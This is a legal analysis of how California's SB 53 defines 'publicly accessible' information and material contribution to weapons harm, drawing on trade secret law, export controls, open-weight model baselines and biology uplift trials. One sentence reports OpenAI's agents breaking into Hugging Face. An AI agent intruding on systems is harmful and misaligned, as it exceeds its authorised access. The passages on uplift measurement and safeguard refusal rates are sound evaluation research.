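Under California's trade secret law, a "compilation" of information can be a trade secret. A repair company's procedure could qualify even if each step were in print, as long as the combination was not generally known and had economic value for that reason, and the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

The vocabulary is the most useful part for SB 53. If a compilation is itself a kind of information, a developer should compare the whole procedure with public sources, not just the facts inside it. That is also a reason not to treat all assembly as assistance, since doing so would put a compilation outside the exclusion even if an identical one were on a public website.

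Trade secret law and SB 53 use different standards of secrecy, however. A combination can be publicly accessible without being generally known, as when the only copy is in a library that few people visit. Trade secret law also protects a company's investment from people who take it improperly, but allows a competitor to work out the same combination independently. SB 53 addresses danger, so it doesn't matter whether the model copied a combination or worked it out, or whether anyone tried to keep it secret.

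### If every answer is a synthesis

A developer could object that a language model synthesises everything it writes. The copy of SB 53 in AGORA defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". If synthesis alone took an answer outside the exclusion, the exclusion would cover little beyond word-for-word recitation, and the words "substantially similar" would have almost no effect.

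The objection defeats any test based on how the model produced its answer, but not the single-source interpretation, which compares the answer with what is public. Under that interpretation, if a chatbot drew on a thousand documents and produced roughly the same explanation of a carburettor as an encyclopedia, the exclusion would apply. It would also cover standard definitions, textbook explanations and well-known procedures, however the model composed them.

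Small combinations are harder to classify. Suppose one website lists the spark plug that fits a mower, another gives the correct gap for that plug, and a chatbot puts both facts in one sentence. That sentence connects the mower to the gap, which no single page does. It would therefore fall outside the exclusion under a strict single-source test, although anyone could combine the two facts in a moment.

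The word "substantially" gives a court some room to avoid that result. The court could consider how much skill the assembly required, as Judge Warren did. Combining two facts takes almost no skill, while choosing among conflicting instructions for an unfamiliar engine takes much more. This test would still judge the content rather than each user's ability, but SB 53 doesn't specify how much skill is enough.

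Mistakes about small combinations are also a weaker objection than they seem, because a trivial combination of two public facts would almost never meet the definition's other requirements.

The fact-by-fact interpretation has the opposite problem, because it could exclude too much. Specialists publish much of what they know in textbooks and journals, so a developer could break many expert answers into pieces that are each public somewhere. In the mower example, a developer could exclude 29 of the 30 steps this way, even though no novice had ever managed to put them together. The weapons clause would then cover mainly new discoveries and unpublished tricks, which is hard to reconcile with its focus on expert-level help.

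### Proving that a combination is public

To apply the single-source interpretation, a developer could search for the closest public match to the model's answer. Specialists could compare the two and list what the model contributed, such as a corrected instruction or a different order of steps. A failed search wouldn't prove that no match exists, so the developer should record where it looked and for how long. If someone later published a similar procedure, the exclusion could take effect even if the model hadn't changed.

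Proving fact by fact that the information was publicly available would be more awkward, because the developer would need to identify the twelve manuals, the relevant pages and the correct instruction wherever two conflicted. Making that list would be much of the work of assembling the information. For a weapon, publishing the list could create the guide that the developer claimed was already available.

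Under the text in AGORA, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect public safety. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This would let the developer withhold the list of sources, but outside readers could not then check whether the combination was public.

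## What export-control exclusions for public information suggest

Export officials also have to decide when technical knowledge is public. US export law restricts knowledge as well as goods, because a foreign factory that learns how to make a part no longer has to buy it. *Technical data*, in the federal government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists blueprints, plans and instructions among the information the arms regulations cover, but those regulations exempt knowledge that is already public. Export law is therefore the closest developed body of rules to SB 53's treatment of weapons assistance.

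Three federal departments run these controls. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover commercial products and know-how that may also have military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations ("the arms regulations") cover military equipment. The Energy Department's Part 810 covers help with foreign nuclear activities.

### How each department defines public information

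The Commerce Department exempts "published" technology and software from its export controls. Section 734.7, reproduced in eCFR's *Published*, defines something as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy, open libraries, open conferences and public websites. A manuscript submitted to a journal also counts if its author intends it to become public once accepted.

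Section 734.8 exempts technology that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research here means work whose results scientists ordinarily share and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption can therefore cover knowledge that the public cannot yet read. SB 53 has no such rule, and a manuscript awaiting publication is unlikely to count as "publicly accessible".

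The arms regulations use the term "public domain" in a sense unrelated to copyright. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* defines it as published information that is generally accessible to the public through certain channels, such as bookstores, libraries, patents and second-class mail. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the rest of the list, which includes fundamental research at US universities and public release in any form "after approval" by the relevant government agency.

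The Department of Energy's nuclear rules, known as Part 810, also exempt certain publicly available information and technology, according to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*. The rules describe such information as generally accessible to the public without restriction.

These definitions don't depend on whether a particular recipient could have found or understood the information. An exporter checks where the information is available, as the librarian did in the lawnmower example, and doesn't need a control group. This supports reading SB 53's exclusion as a comparison of sources rather than a test of uplift.

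### Access, price and leaks

SB 53 leaves open whether a workshop manual that the manufacturer sells only to authorised dealers is publicly accessible. The three departments' tests help with this question. The manual would fail Commerce's test and the State Department's, because an ordinary buyer can't get it. If anyone could buy it for $900, it would pass Commerce's current test, which has no price limit.

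Commerce's older rule, *Published information and software* in the Code of Federal Regulations, was stricter about price and looser about readership than the current one. A publication for general distribution had to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproducing and distributing it, but a publication for specialists in one discipline could also qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs these controls, replaced that definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The departments aligned only some of their definitions that year, so even export law has no single meaning of "public" for California to borrow.

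A leak, such as a dealer posting the restricted manual online without permission, is a harder case. Commerce addressed a related problem in guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), where a researcher's grant required the Energy Department's clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance did not bring the paper under Commerce's regulations, although the researcher could face penalties under other laws.

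The State Department's definition is stricter, since its general category for public release requires government approval. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a new definition of "public domain" that would have explicitly excluded material released without authorisation. Export Law Blog complained that a proposed State Department definition seemed to be written by people who knew very little about the internet.

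| Question | Commerce: "published" | State: "public domain" | SB 53: "publicly accessible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get it? | The public, with no limits on passing it on | The public, through listed channels | The public, with no further detail |
| Is there a price limit? | Not in the current text | None stated | None stated |
| Does an unauthorised release count? | Probably, judging by the 2011 guidance | Doubtful | Probably, because the word describes access |

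Commerce's approach to leaks fits SB 53 better because "accessible" describes what people can get, and an attacker can read a leaked manual as easily as an authorised one. A leak could therefore shrink the risk a developer has to assess just when the information becomes more widely available. That result is uncomfortable, but the exclusion concerns what the model adds to public information, and the leak would already have made the manual public.

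### The book and the disk

The best-known dispute over whether the form of information matters in export control is *Karn v. Department of State*. In 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book contained printed source code for encryption, and the department then treated encryption software as a munition. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its control.

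Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the book's source code. This time the department decided that the disk was a defense article, its term for an item on the munitions list, so Karn would need a licence. It explained that the disk was not an exact copy of the printed pages, because each program had its own file and a user could easily compile it into working software. A reader could type in the code from the book instead, but that would take time and a typing mistake could stop the program working.

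Karn lost two appeals within the department and sued in 1995. Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled against him the following year. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the government put on the munitions list, so Richey did not decide whether the department had good reason to treat the disk differently from the book.

On Karn's First Amendment claim, Richey assumed that the code was protected speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned that people abroad could use the disk to encrypt their messages, not that the code expressed an idea. Karn also argued that the same encryption methods were already available abroad, but Richey left that judgment to the executive branch. The case therefore gives little help to a developer who wants a court to compare its model with other sources.

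The appeals court never ruled on the difference between the book and the disk. The government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, and the court sent the case back in early 1997 to be reconsidered under the new rules. Commerce relaxed its controls on public source code in 2000.

Unlike the steps from the twelve manuals, Karn's code was all in one public book, but the department still found a relevant difference. If a California court followed that reasoning, "substantially similar form" would require more than matching content. Suppose the only public source for a mower part is a drawing, and a chatbot produces a file that a cutting machine can use to make the part. The file might fall outside the exclusion because the user no longer has to turn the drawing into machine instructions.

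A chatbot's answer shouldn't count as a different form just because it is digital. Its text is always easier to copy than a printed page, so library books would never count as public sources if that were enough. The word "substantially" leaves room to ignore small conveniences, such as not having to type out a paragraph. Preparing a file for a cutting machine takes skill and time, so being given one is more than a small convenience.

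Commerce still treats some formats differently. Section 734.7 continues to control some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a machine that makes firearms or certain firearm parts. The exception for gun files doesn't mention a printed drawing of the same part. This supports giving "form" some weight in SB 53, although Commerce named the formats it was worried about and California's Legislature did not.

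### Help based on public information

The arms regulations also control "defense services", which may involve no secret information. eCFR's *Defense service* defines the main kind as assistance, including training, to foreign persons in activities such as designing, producing, repairing or using defense articles. The definition has no exception for public information.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* explicitly requires a US person to get the State Department's approval before providing defense services, even if "all the information relied upon" is in the public domain. For example, if the repair manual for an army vehicle on the munitions list is free online, an American mechanic can send it to a foreign army without a licence under these regulations, but needs approval to teach that army's mechanics how to use the manual.

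The regulations also distinguish between levels of training. They exempt training the recipient of lawfully exported equipment in its basic operation and maintenance, but not in more advanced repairs. This distinction is the closest these rules come to SB 53's "expert-level", and it doesn't depend on whether the trainees could have learned the repairs elsewhere.

A separate Commerce rule, section 744.6, bars US persons from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world without a licence (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*). It also covers nuclear explosive devices and missiles in some countries. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist such work.

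The same section's rules on advanced computer chips expressly exclude published information and fundamental research, but the weapons rule contains no such statement. Lawyers can reasonably infer that Commerce chose not to let someone excuse a service to a weapons programme by showing that the advice came from books. The inference isn't certain, because Commerce may have included the statement about chips only to clarify a complicated rule.

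The definition of support may cover public documents. It includes sending an item "not subject to the EAR" (the Commerce Department's export regulations) from one foreign country to another when the sender knows a weapons programme will use it. Published technology is not subject to the EAR, so a literal reading could cover sending a published manual this way. That would be a surprising use of the rule, and the First Amendment might limit it.

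Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells researchers that the public-information exclusion does not apply if there is reason to believe that someone may use the information for weapons of mass destruction. Section 734.7 does not contain that exception, but a researcher who followed the advice would be less likely to break the rule on support. Stony Brook University says that even public information may need a licence if the recipient is in an embargoed country.

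These rules are the best support in export law for separating information from assistance in SB 53. Coaching based on a public manual can be controlled even when the manual itself is not. A developer that interprets California's exclusion as covering all coaching based on public facts would be reading it more broadly than the departments read theirs.

### The dispute over public-domain services

Under the service rule, an American can post a lesson online for the whole world but may need approval to give the same lesson to one foreign student. In 2011, the State Department proposed to remove this inconsistency by no longer controlling training that relied only on public-domain information.

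The Department of State revised its plans in *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* and again in 2015. For much of the assistance it covered, the 2015 proposal would have made control depend on whether the helper already knew relevant US technical data. A mechanic who had worked on the equipment could then have needed approval to give a lesson that an outsider could give freely. The rule would have accounted for what an experienced teacher may add to the public text.

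None of these proposals replaced the main definition. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) took another approach and had no general exception for public information. It would have added controls on some intelligence and military assistance even when no military equipment was involved, but not on training "entirely composed of" general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

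Because of the word "entirely", a course with nine lessons of textbook physics and one on a particular foreign force's equipment would have lost this exception altogether. SB 53's exclusion would probably remove the nine textbook lessons and leave only the tenth to assess.

To protect casual discussion, the 2024 proposal would also have limited the intelligence control to compensated help. The department said it did not want to control hobbyists who comment on public satellite images, but it acknowledged that compensation might be a poor test and asked for alternatives. SB 53 does not distinguish between professional and casual help, and a free chatbot's answer can be as useful as a paid one's.

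As of June 8, 2026, the older definition of defense services was still in force. On the same day as the State Department's proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed a clearer definition of "support" and wider controls on help to foreign militaries. By August 13, 2026, Commerce had not added the wider military control to section 744.6.

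### "Material contribution" in a licence application

Under Section 744.6, Commerce must deny a licence for support to a weapons programme if the support "would make a material contribution" to it, a phrase very close to SB 53's "materially contribute". Almost any service that may help counts as support, and officials then decide separately whether the contribution is material.

The section doesn't specify whether to consider what the programme could have done without the help. For some chip-related activities, though, Commerce reviews an application case by case if an item outside the licence requirement "performs the same function". This is a comparison with a substitute, and Commerce's standard for weapons doesn't include one.

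The contrast modestly supports the absolute reading of "materially contribute". But Commerce wrote the chip rules for a different purpose, and its officials may consider alternatives when they judge a contribution to a weapons programme, even though the text doesn't tell them to. A California court would probably learn more from the state's negligence cases, where judges have explained how to treat harm that would have happened anyway.

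### Where the analogy breaks down

Export controls require permission, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A general provision in the eCFR requires a person to get approval before providing a defense service unless an exemption applies. A very broad definition causes fewer problems when officials can approve the harmless cases. SB 53 has no approval process, but counting too much help as assistance usually leads only to extra reporting, so this difference doesn't give developers a good reason to define assistance more narrowly than export law does.

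A bigger difference is that the service rules depend on who is being taught. An American mechanic doesn't provide a defense service by teaching an American class, but giving the same lesson to foreign students may require approval. The government may also refuse to help a foreign army for diplomatic reasons, even if the army could easily find another teacher. So although the service rules ignore alternatives, that is weak evidence that a law about the risk of mass casualties should ignore them too.

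Under Commerce's rule, it also matters what the person providing help knows. A consultant who takes a job with a weapons programme knows whom the work will help, while a developer rarely knows what an anonymous chatbot user intends. SB 53's weapons clause doesn't require such knowledge.

The current sections on published information, defense services and support for weapons programmes don't mention answers from AI models. Anyone applying them to a chatbot would first have to decide whether its developer provides assistance when no employee sees the conversation. The definition of military training gives some support for the view that it does, because it includes instruction through correspondence courses and "media of all kinds". But that definition covers training for foreign military units and forces, and it was written for people who chose to teach them.

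An exporter can ask the government whether export controls cover an item. Federal regulations provide a procedure for deciding whether the munitions list covers an article or service, and Karn used it for both the book and the disk. The Commerce Department also gives advisory opinions. SB 53 creates no similar procedure, so a developer has to decide for itself whether to treat a $900 manual or a leaked document as public.

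## Whether open-weight models and other AI tools count as public sources

A person wrote the $900 manual, so the developer only has to ask whether the public can get it. Many people now get repair advice from AI instead, but under SB 53's exclusion, a public source counts only if it is "other than a foundation model".

Suppose no manual or website contains the 30-step procedure for rebuilding the old mower engine, but an open-weight model gives nearly the same steps to anyone who asks. The exclusion almost certainly doesn't apply. The definition of a foundation model in *California SB 53* (2025) has no exception for small, free or downloadable models, so an ordinary open-weight chatbot qualifies, as does the developer's own previous model.

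An open-weight model's parameters are themselves public, but a file of several billion numbers is not similar in form to repair instructions. Someone has to run the model to get the instructions, and then the source of the instructions is a foundation model.

The restriction matters only when no other source has the content. If the open-weight model repeats a free manual, the developer can cite the manual instead.

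### What SB 1047 would have allowed

The developer would have had a better argument under SB 1047, which ruled out only "covered" models and their derivatives as public sources. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or if it was fine-tuned from a covered model on a large enough scale. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a company couldn't release a covered model's weights and then cite a downloaded copy as a public source.

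Smaller open-weight models fell outside these definitions, and some of them are very capable. One is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of SB 1047's threshold. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of overall capability, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model about as good as GPT-5 could have argued that Kimi already gave the public the same information.

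The argument might still have failed. SB 1047 required the information to be reasonably accessible to an "ordinary person", and few people own hardware that can run such a large model, although a hosting service can run it for them. Information may also not be "accessible" if a model would write it on request but nobody has asked yet. However, the bill ruled out only some models as sources, which implied that others could qualify.

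SB 53 removes this argument for every general-purpose model, which produces an odd result. A company whose only model used 6% of the computing threshold isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the act, but a frontier developer must still assess identical help from its own model. The act's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may need legislation later, which makes it harder to argue that legislators considered them a harmless part of the background.

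### Four borderline sources

A rough test for less obvious sources is whether the public could still get the information if every foundation model were switched off. The statute doesn't set out this test, but it follows from the exclusion's wording.

| Source | Available with foundation models off? | Likely result under the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A web page that a chatbot wrote | Yes | Probably counts, unless the developer published it |
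| An AI summary in a search engine | No, but the linked pages are | Only the linked pages count |
| A narrow design tool | Yes | May count |
| A human text that only a model could find | Yes | The text counts, but finding it is still assistance |

A web page that reproduces a chatbot's answer is the hardest case. If a hobbyist asks a chatbot for a repair guide and posts the answer online, people can read it without using a foundation model. The word "accessible" concerns where people can get the information, which favours counting the page as a public source. But one could also argue that the chatbot is the real source and the page is only a copy.

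Counting every AI-written page as a public source would create an easy way around the law. A developer could post thousands of its model's answers the day before release and claim they were all public. A court would have good reason to reject this, because those pages would show what the model adds, not what people already had. Ignoring every AI-written page isn't practical, since nobody can reliably tell whether an AI wrote an anonymous repair guide. A sensible compromise is to count pages that people unconnected to the developer published before the assessment. The statute doesn't contain that rule, so a developer that uses it should explain it.

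Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their links. If the summary only repeats a linked page, the developer can rely on that page. If it combines twelve manuals into a procedure that none of them contains, the procedure comes from a foundation model and doesn't count as a public source. Search results are therefore no longer a clear baseline, including in studies whose control groups use ordinary search.

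A narrow tool may fall outside the definition of a foundation model. A program that calculates carburettor settings from engine measurements isn't designed for general output, even if its developer used a lot of data. Biological design tools, which scientists use to predict or design molecules such as proteins, can be narrow in the same way. Scientists sometimes call the largest ones "foundation models", but they count as foundation models under the statute only if they meet its definition.

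The developer would still have to show that the public can use the tool. An interviewee told the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, that more companies were offering biological design through websites and programming interfaces. NTI (2026) says these services give fairly open access to capabilities but hide the underlying models. A service that sells to anyone resembles the $900 manual, while one that vets its customers resembles the manual for authorised dealers. Some are "AI scientist" chatbots, which probably run on foundation models and so wouldn't count.

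When another model operates a free public tool, the tool accounts for only part of the help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may coordinate several biological tools across a project. In the mower example, the public carburettor program would account for the calculated setting, but not for the agent's choice of that program, the measurements it requested, or its instructions to the user about what to do next.

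SB 53's clause about other software also applies here. SB 1047's version expressly included "other models", and its test was whether the covered model contributed to the other software's *ability* to cause harm. SB 53's test is whether the frontier model contributed to the harm itself. An agent that helps a novice use the carburettor program properly may contribute a great deal to the result without making the program more capable, and SB 53 covers that kind of contribution more clearly than SB 1047 did.

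The last case is a text that exists but is nearly impossible to find. Suppose a museum's website has a scan of the engine's original manual, in Hungarian and under the wrong title, and a chatbot finds and translates it. The manual is public, and a faithful translation is probably similar enough in form. The developer can therefore exclude the instructions but must still consider whether finding the manual was expert-level assistance.

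### Whether open-weight models return through "materially contribute"

The ban on citing foundation models as public sources appears only in the exclusion. The main definition requires the developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm, with no instruction about which alternatives to consider. A developer could accept that an open-weight model isn't a public source, then argue that its own model made no difference because the attacker would have used the open-weight one.

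Counting other AI models in the baseline can greatly change a new model's measured uplift. Suppose 5% of novices can rebuild an engine with manuals and a search engine, 30% can if they also have an open-weight model, and 33% can if they have a new closed model instead of the open-weight one. The new model's uplift is 28 percentage points if the baseline leaves out other AI, but 3 points if it includes the open-weight model.

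California's negligence cases give the developer some support, because they consider whether the same harm would have happened anyway. Price wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from switching to an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran models through long simulated cyberattacks and estimated the cost of each run. A run cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as the older of the two.

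But this argument would largely undo the exclusion's restriction, because developers could rely on the same models under a different phrase. It could also excuse every developer. If six companies had equally capable models, each could point to the other five and conclude that its own made no difference.

The comparison with *Soule* is also imperfect. General Motors could blame the force of a crash that had happened, but an open-weight model that the attacker never used is only a possible substitute for the developer's model. The developer would have to show that the attacker would have chosen the open-weight model, got it working and received equally good help from it.

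The better reading therefore excludes other foundation models from both comparisons, although the text doesn't require it. A developer that thinks open-weight models are important could report both figures, 28 points and 3 points, and explain the difference.

Evaluators can already compare a model with both human experts and other models. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against leading closed and open-weight models. On SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 ranked at or near the top and scored higher than every human expert. The comparison with experts helps show whether the model's answers are expert-level. The ranking among models shows whether GPT-5.5 outperforms the others, but it can't show that any information is public.

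### How far open-weight models lag behind

How often a frontier developer could point to an equal open-weight model depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Estimates from the past year vary:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, average since January | 4 months |
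| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) estimated the eight-month lag for DeepSeek's model directly. The six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is the time between the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and that of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cautions that Epoch's four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up.

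None of these figures measures help with weapons. AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about capabilities other than cyber. The lag can differ even for harmless practical work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that involved reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a longer lag than Epoch's overall average. A developer that wants to compare its model's weapons advice with an open-weight model's would have to test both models on weapons questions.

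The lag also weakens the argument that an equally capable model is already freely available. If open-weight models are four months or more behind, the most advanced model usually has no open-weight equal on the day of its release, when its developer's risk summary is due. The argument is stronger a few months later, or for a model that was behind the frontier when it came out.

### The dispute over equally capable free models

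Those who want to count open-weight models argue that restricting a closed model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one, and could even make things worse by sending users to a model with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half of the test's prompts about dangerous biology, while the most cautious model tested refused almost all. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much they wrote, but not whether the answers were right.

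Open-weight models also have benefits that a company gives up if it treats every powerful one as a danger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers change tactics faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

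The main objection to counting open-weight models as public sources is the slippery slope that critics of marginal risk describe, in which developers use each release to justify the next. The least careful developer would then in effect set the standard for everyone else. Open weights worsen this problem because nobody can reverse a release. People keep their copies and can remove the safeguards.

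Critics of the comparison can also argue that a temporary lead is valuable. AISI describes the lag on cyber tasks as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If a developer ignores its lead because an open-weight model will soon catch up, the state gets less warning.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which supports the critics' case. The claim that restricting one model is pointless may justify releasing it, but is a poor reason not to tell the state what the model can do. If an open-weight model gives the same dangerous help, officials have more reason to know about that help, particularly since the open-weight model's maker may have no duty to tell them. This argument is weaker if the developer's own framework would require it to withhold its model.

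### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer can compare its model with the tools people had at a fixed date, such as the end of 2021, or with those they have now. OpenAI uses a fixed date.

Suppose 10% of novices could repair a mower at the fixed date. A company then releases four models, each slightly better than the last, and an open-weight model matches each one before the company releases the next. The company's threshold for material uplift is 20 percentage points.

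| Model | Novices who succeed | Uplift over the fixed baseline | Uplift over the moving baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 22% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Third | 28% | 18 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 34% | 24 points | 6 points |

The fourth model crosses the threshold with the fixed baseline, but no model ever crosses it with the moving baseline, even though more than three times as many novices now succeed. The company could keep releasing such models without reporting material uplift until nearly every novice succeeded.

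Under the fixed baseline, every later model that is at least as good as the fourth will also cross the threshold, even if it adds nothing to the tools people already use. The result still describes the effect of AI as a whole since the fixed date, but it no longer shows which model caused it. Researchers would also find the old conditions harder and harder to recreate as search engines change and novices get used to working with AI.

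SB 53's exclusion combines the two approaches. It applies to information that "is" publicly accessible, so a newly published manual can count, but a foundation model never counts as a public source. The baseline therefore changes with what people publish, but not with what AI models can do, at least not directly. If a court counted all AI-written web pages, however, the baseline would gradually rise as AI models became more capable.

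### How export rules treated published weights

Federal export rules took the opposite approach in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on AI chips and models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. Open-weight models were exempt under the Commerce Department's existing exemption for published technology and software, as the National Law Review explains. The exemption generally also covered models built from open-weight ones, except some that had enough additional training.

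According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also didn't control closed models that were less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the best open-weight model scored 150 on some test, and a company had two closed models above that training threshold that scored 145 and 155. The rule would control only the one that scored 155. If an open-weight model that scored 160 were then released, the company could export both without a licence under this control.

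This was a moving baseline with the weakness critics describe, since one company's release could exempt another company's model from licensing. It made more sense for exports than it would for SB 53, because a licence can't keep a capability from a foreign buyer who can download an equal model. Disclosure under SB 53 can still inform officials about a capability that is already widespread.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the 2025 rule, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

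The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It concluded on May 12, 2026, that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce formally rescinds it. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the rule counted as a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury says this leaves companies to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

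If Commerce rescinds the rule, it won't necessarily be rejecting the exemption for open-weight models. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" as a whole, and the exemption for published technology is older and separate. Commerce also never enforced the new control on weights, so there is no record of how officials would have decided whether a closed model was weaker than an open-weight one.

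The rule still helps in interpreting SB 53 because it shows how a law can let the existence of open-weight models relax the requirements for closed ones. California enacted its exclusion eight months later and ruled out foundation models as public sources. There is no sign that legislators had the export rule in mind, but a developer that wants to use an open-weight model as its baseline is asking for something close to the federal approach under a differently worded statute.

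## What controlled studies used as their comparison and what they found

SB 53 doesn't let a developer cite another foundation model as a public source, and researchers in most uplift trials have also tried to keep their control groups from using AI. Those groups usually had access to the ordinary internet, which is close to the set of sources SB 53 allows. Results differ on how much a model helps beyond that.

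### The first trials

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plans, meaning that any differences were small enough to be explained by chance. OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 that year with 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon's study of July 2026, summarises both trials. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

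Later company trials were often smaller. Amazon's summary includes a 2025 Anthropic trial with 8 to 10 people in each condition, which reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. With groups that small, one unusually able participant could change either figure substantially. Anthropic's trials nonetheless contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

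### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could use internet searches and other non-AI sources. The other group could also use several leading 2025 models and check one model's answer against another's.

Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so for novices without them. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. The effect is large, and the group with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

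The exception, a long task, is more informative about baselines than the other seven because the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed much of what the models could have added, because participants only had to read the paper, not find it. Other possible reasons are that some models refused to help with this task and that the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, much of a model's uplift can come from finding the right public document, and a comparison with a control group that already has the document will show little uplift.

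The trial also bears on the absolute reading. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a specialist who graded only the models' own answers would have overestimated how well these novices did with the models' help.

### Work in a laboratory

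*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks with harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but couldn't post on them or email anyone for advice. The other 77 had the same access, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off.

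The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The trial could not have shown that the models added nothing. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with an effect anywhere from a 10-point drop in the completion rate to a 7-point rise.

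Other measures were more favourable to the models. Participants with access to them did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was significant among all 153 participants. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They ran this analysis because the main result was so uninformative, and it therefore deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

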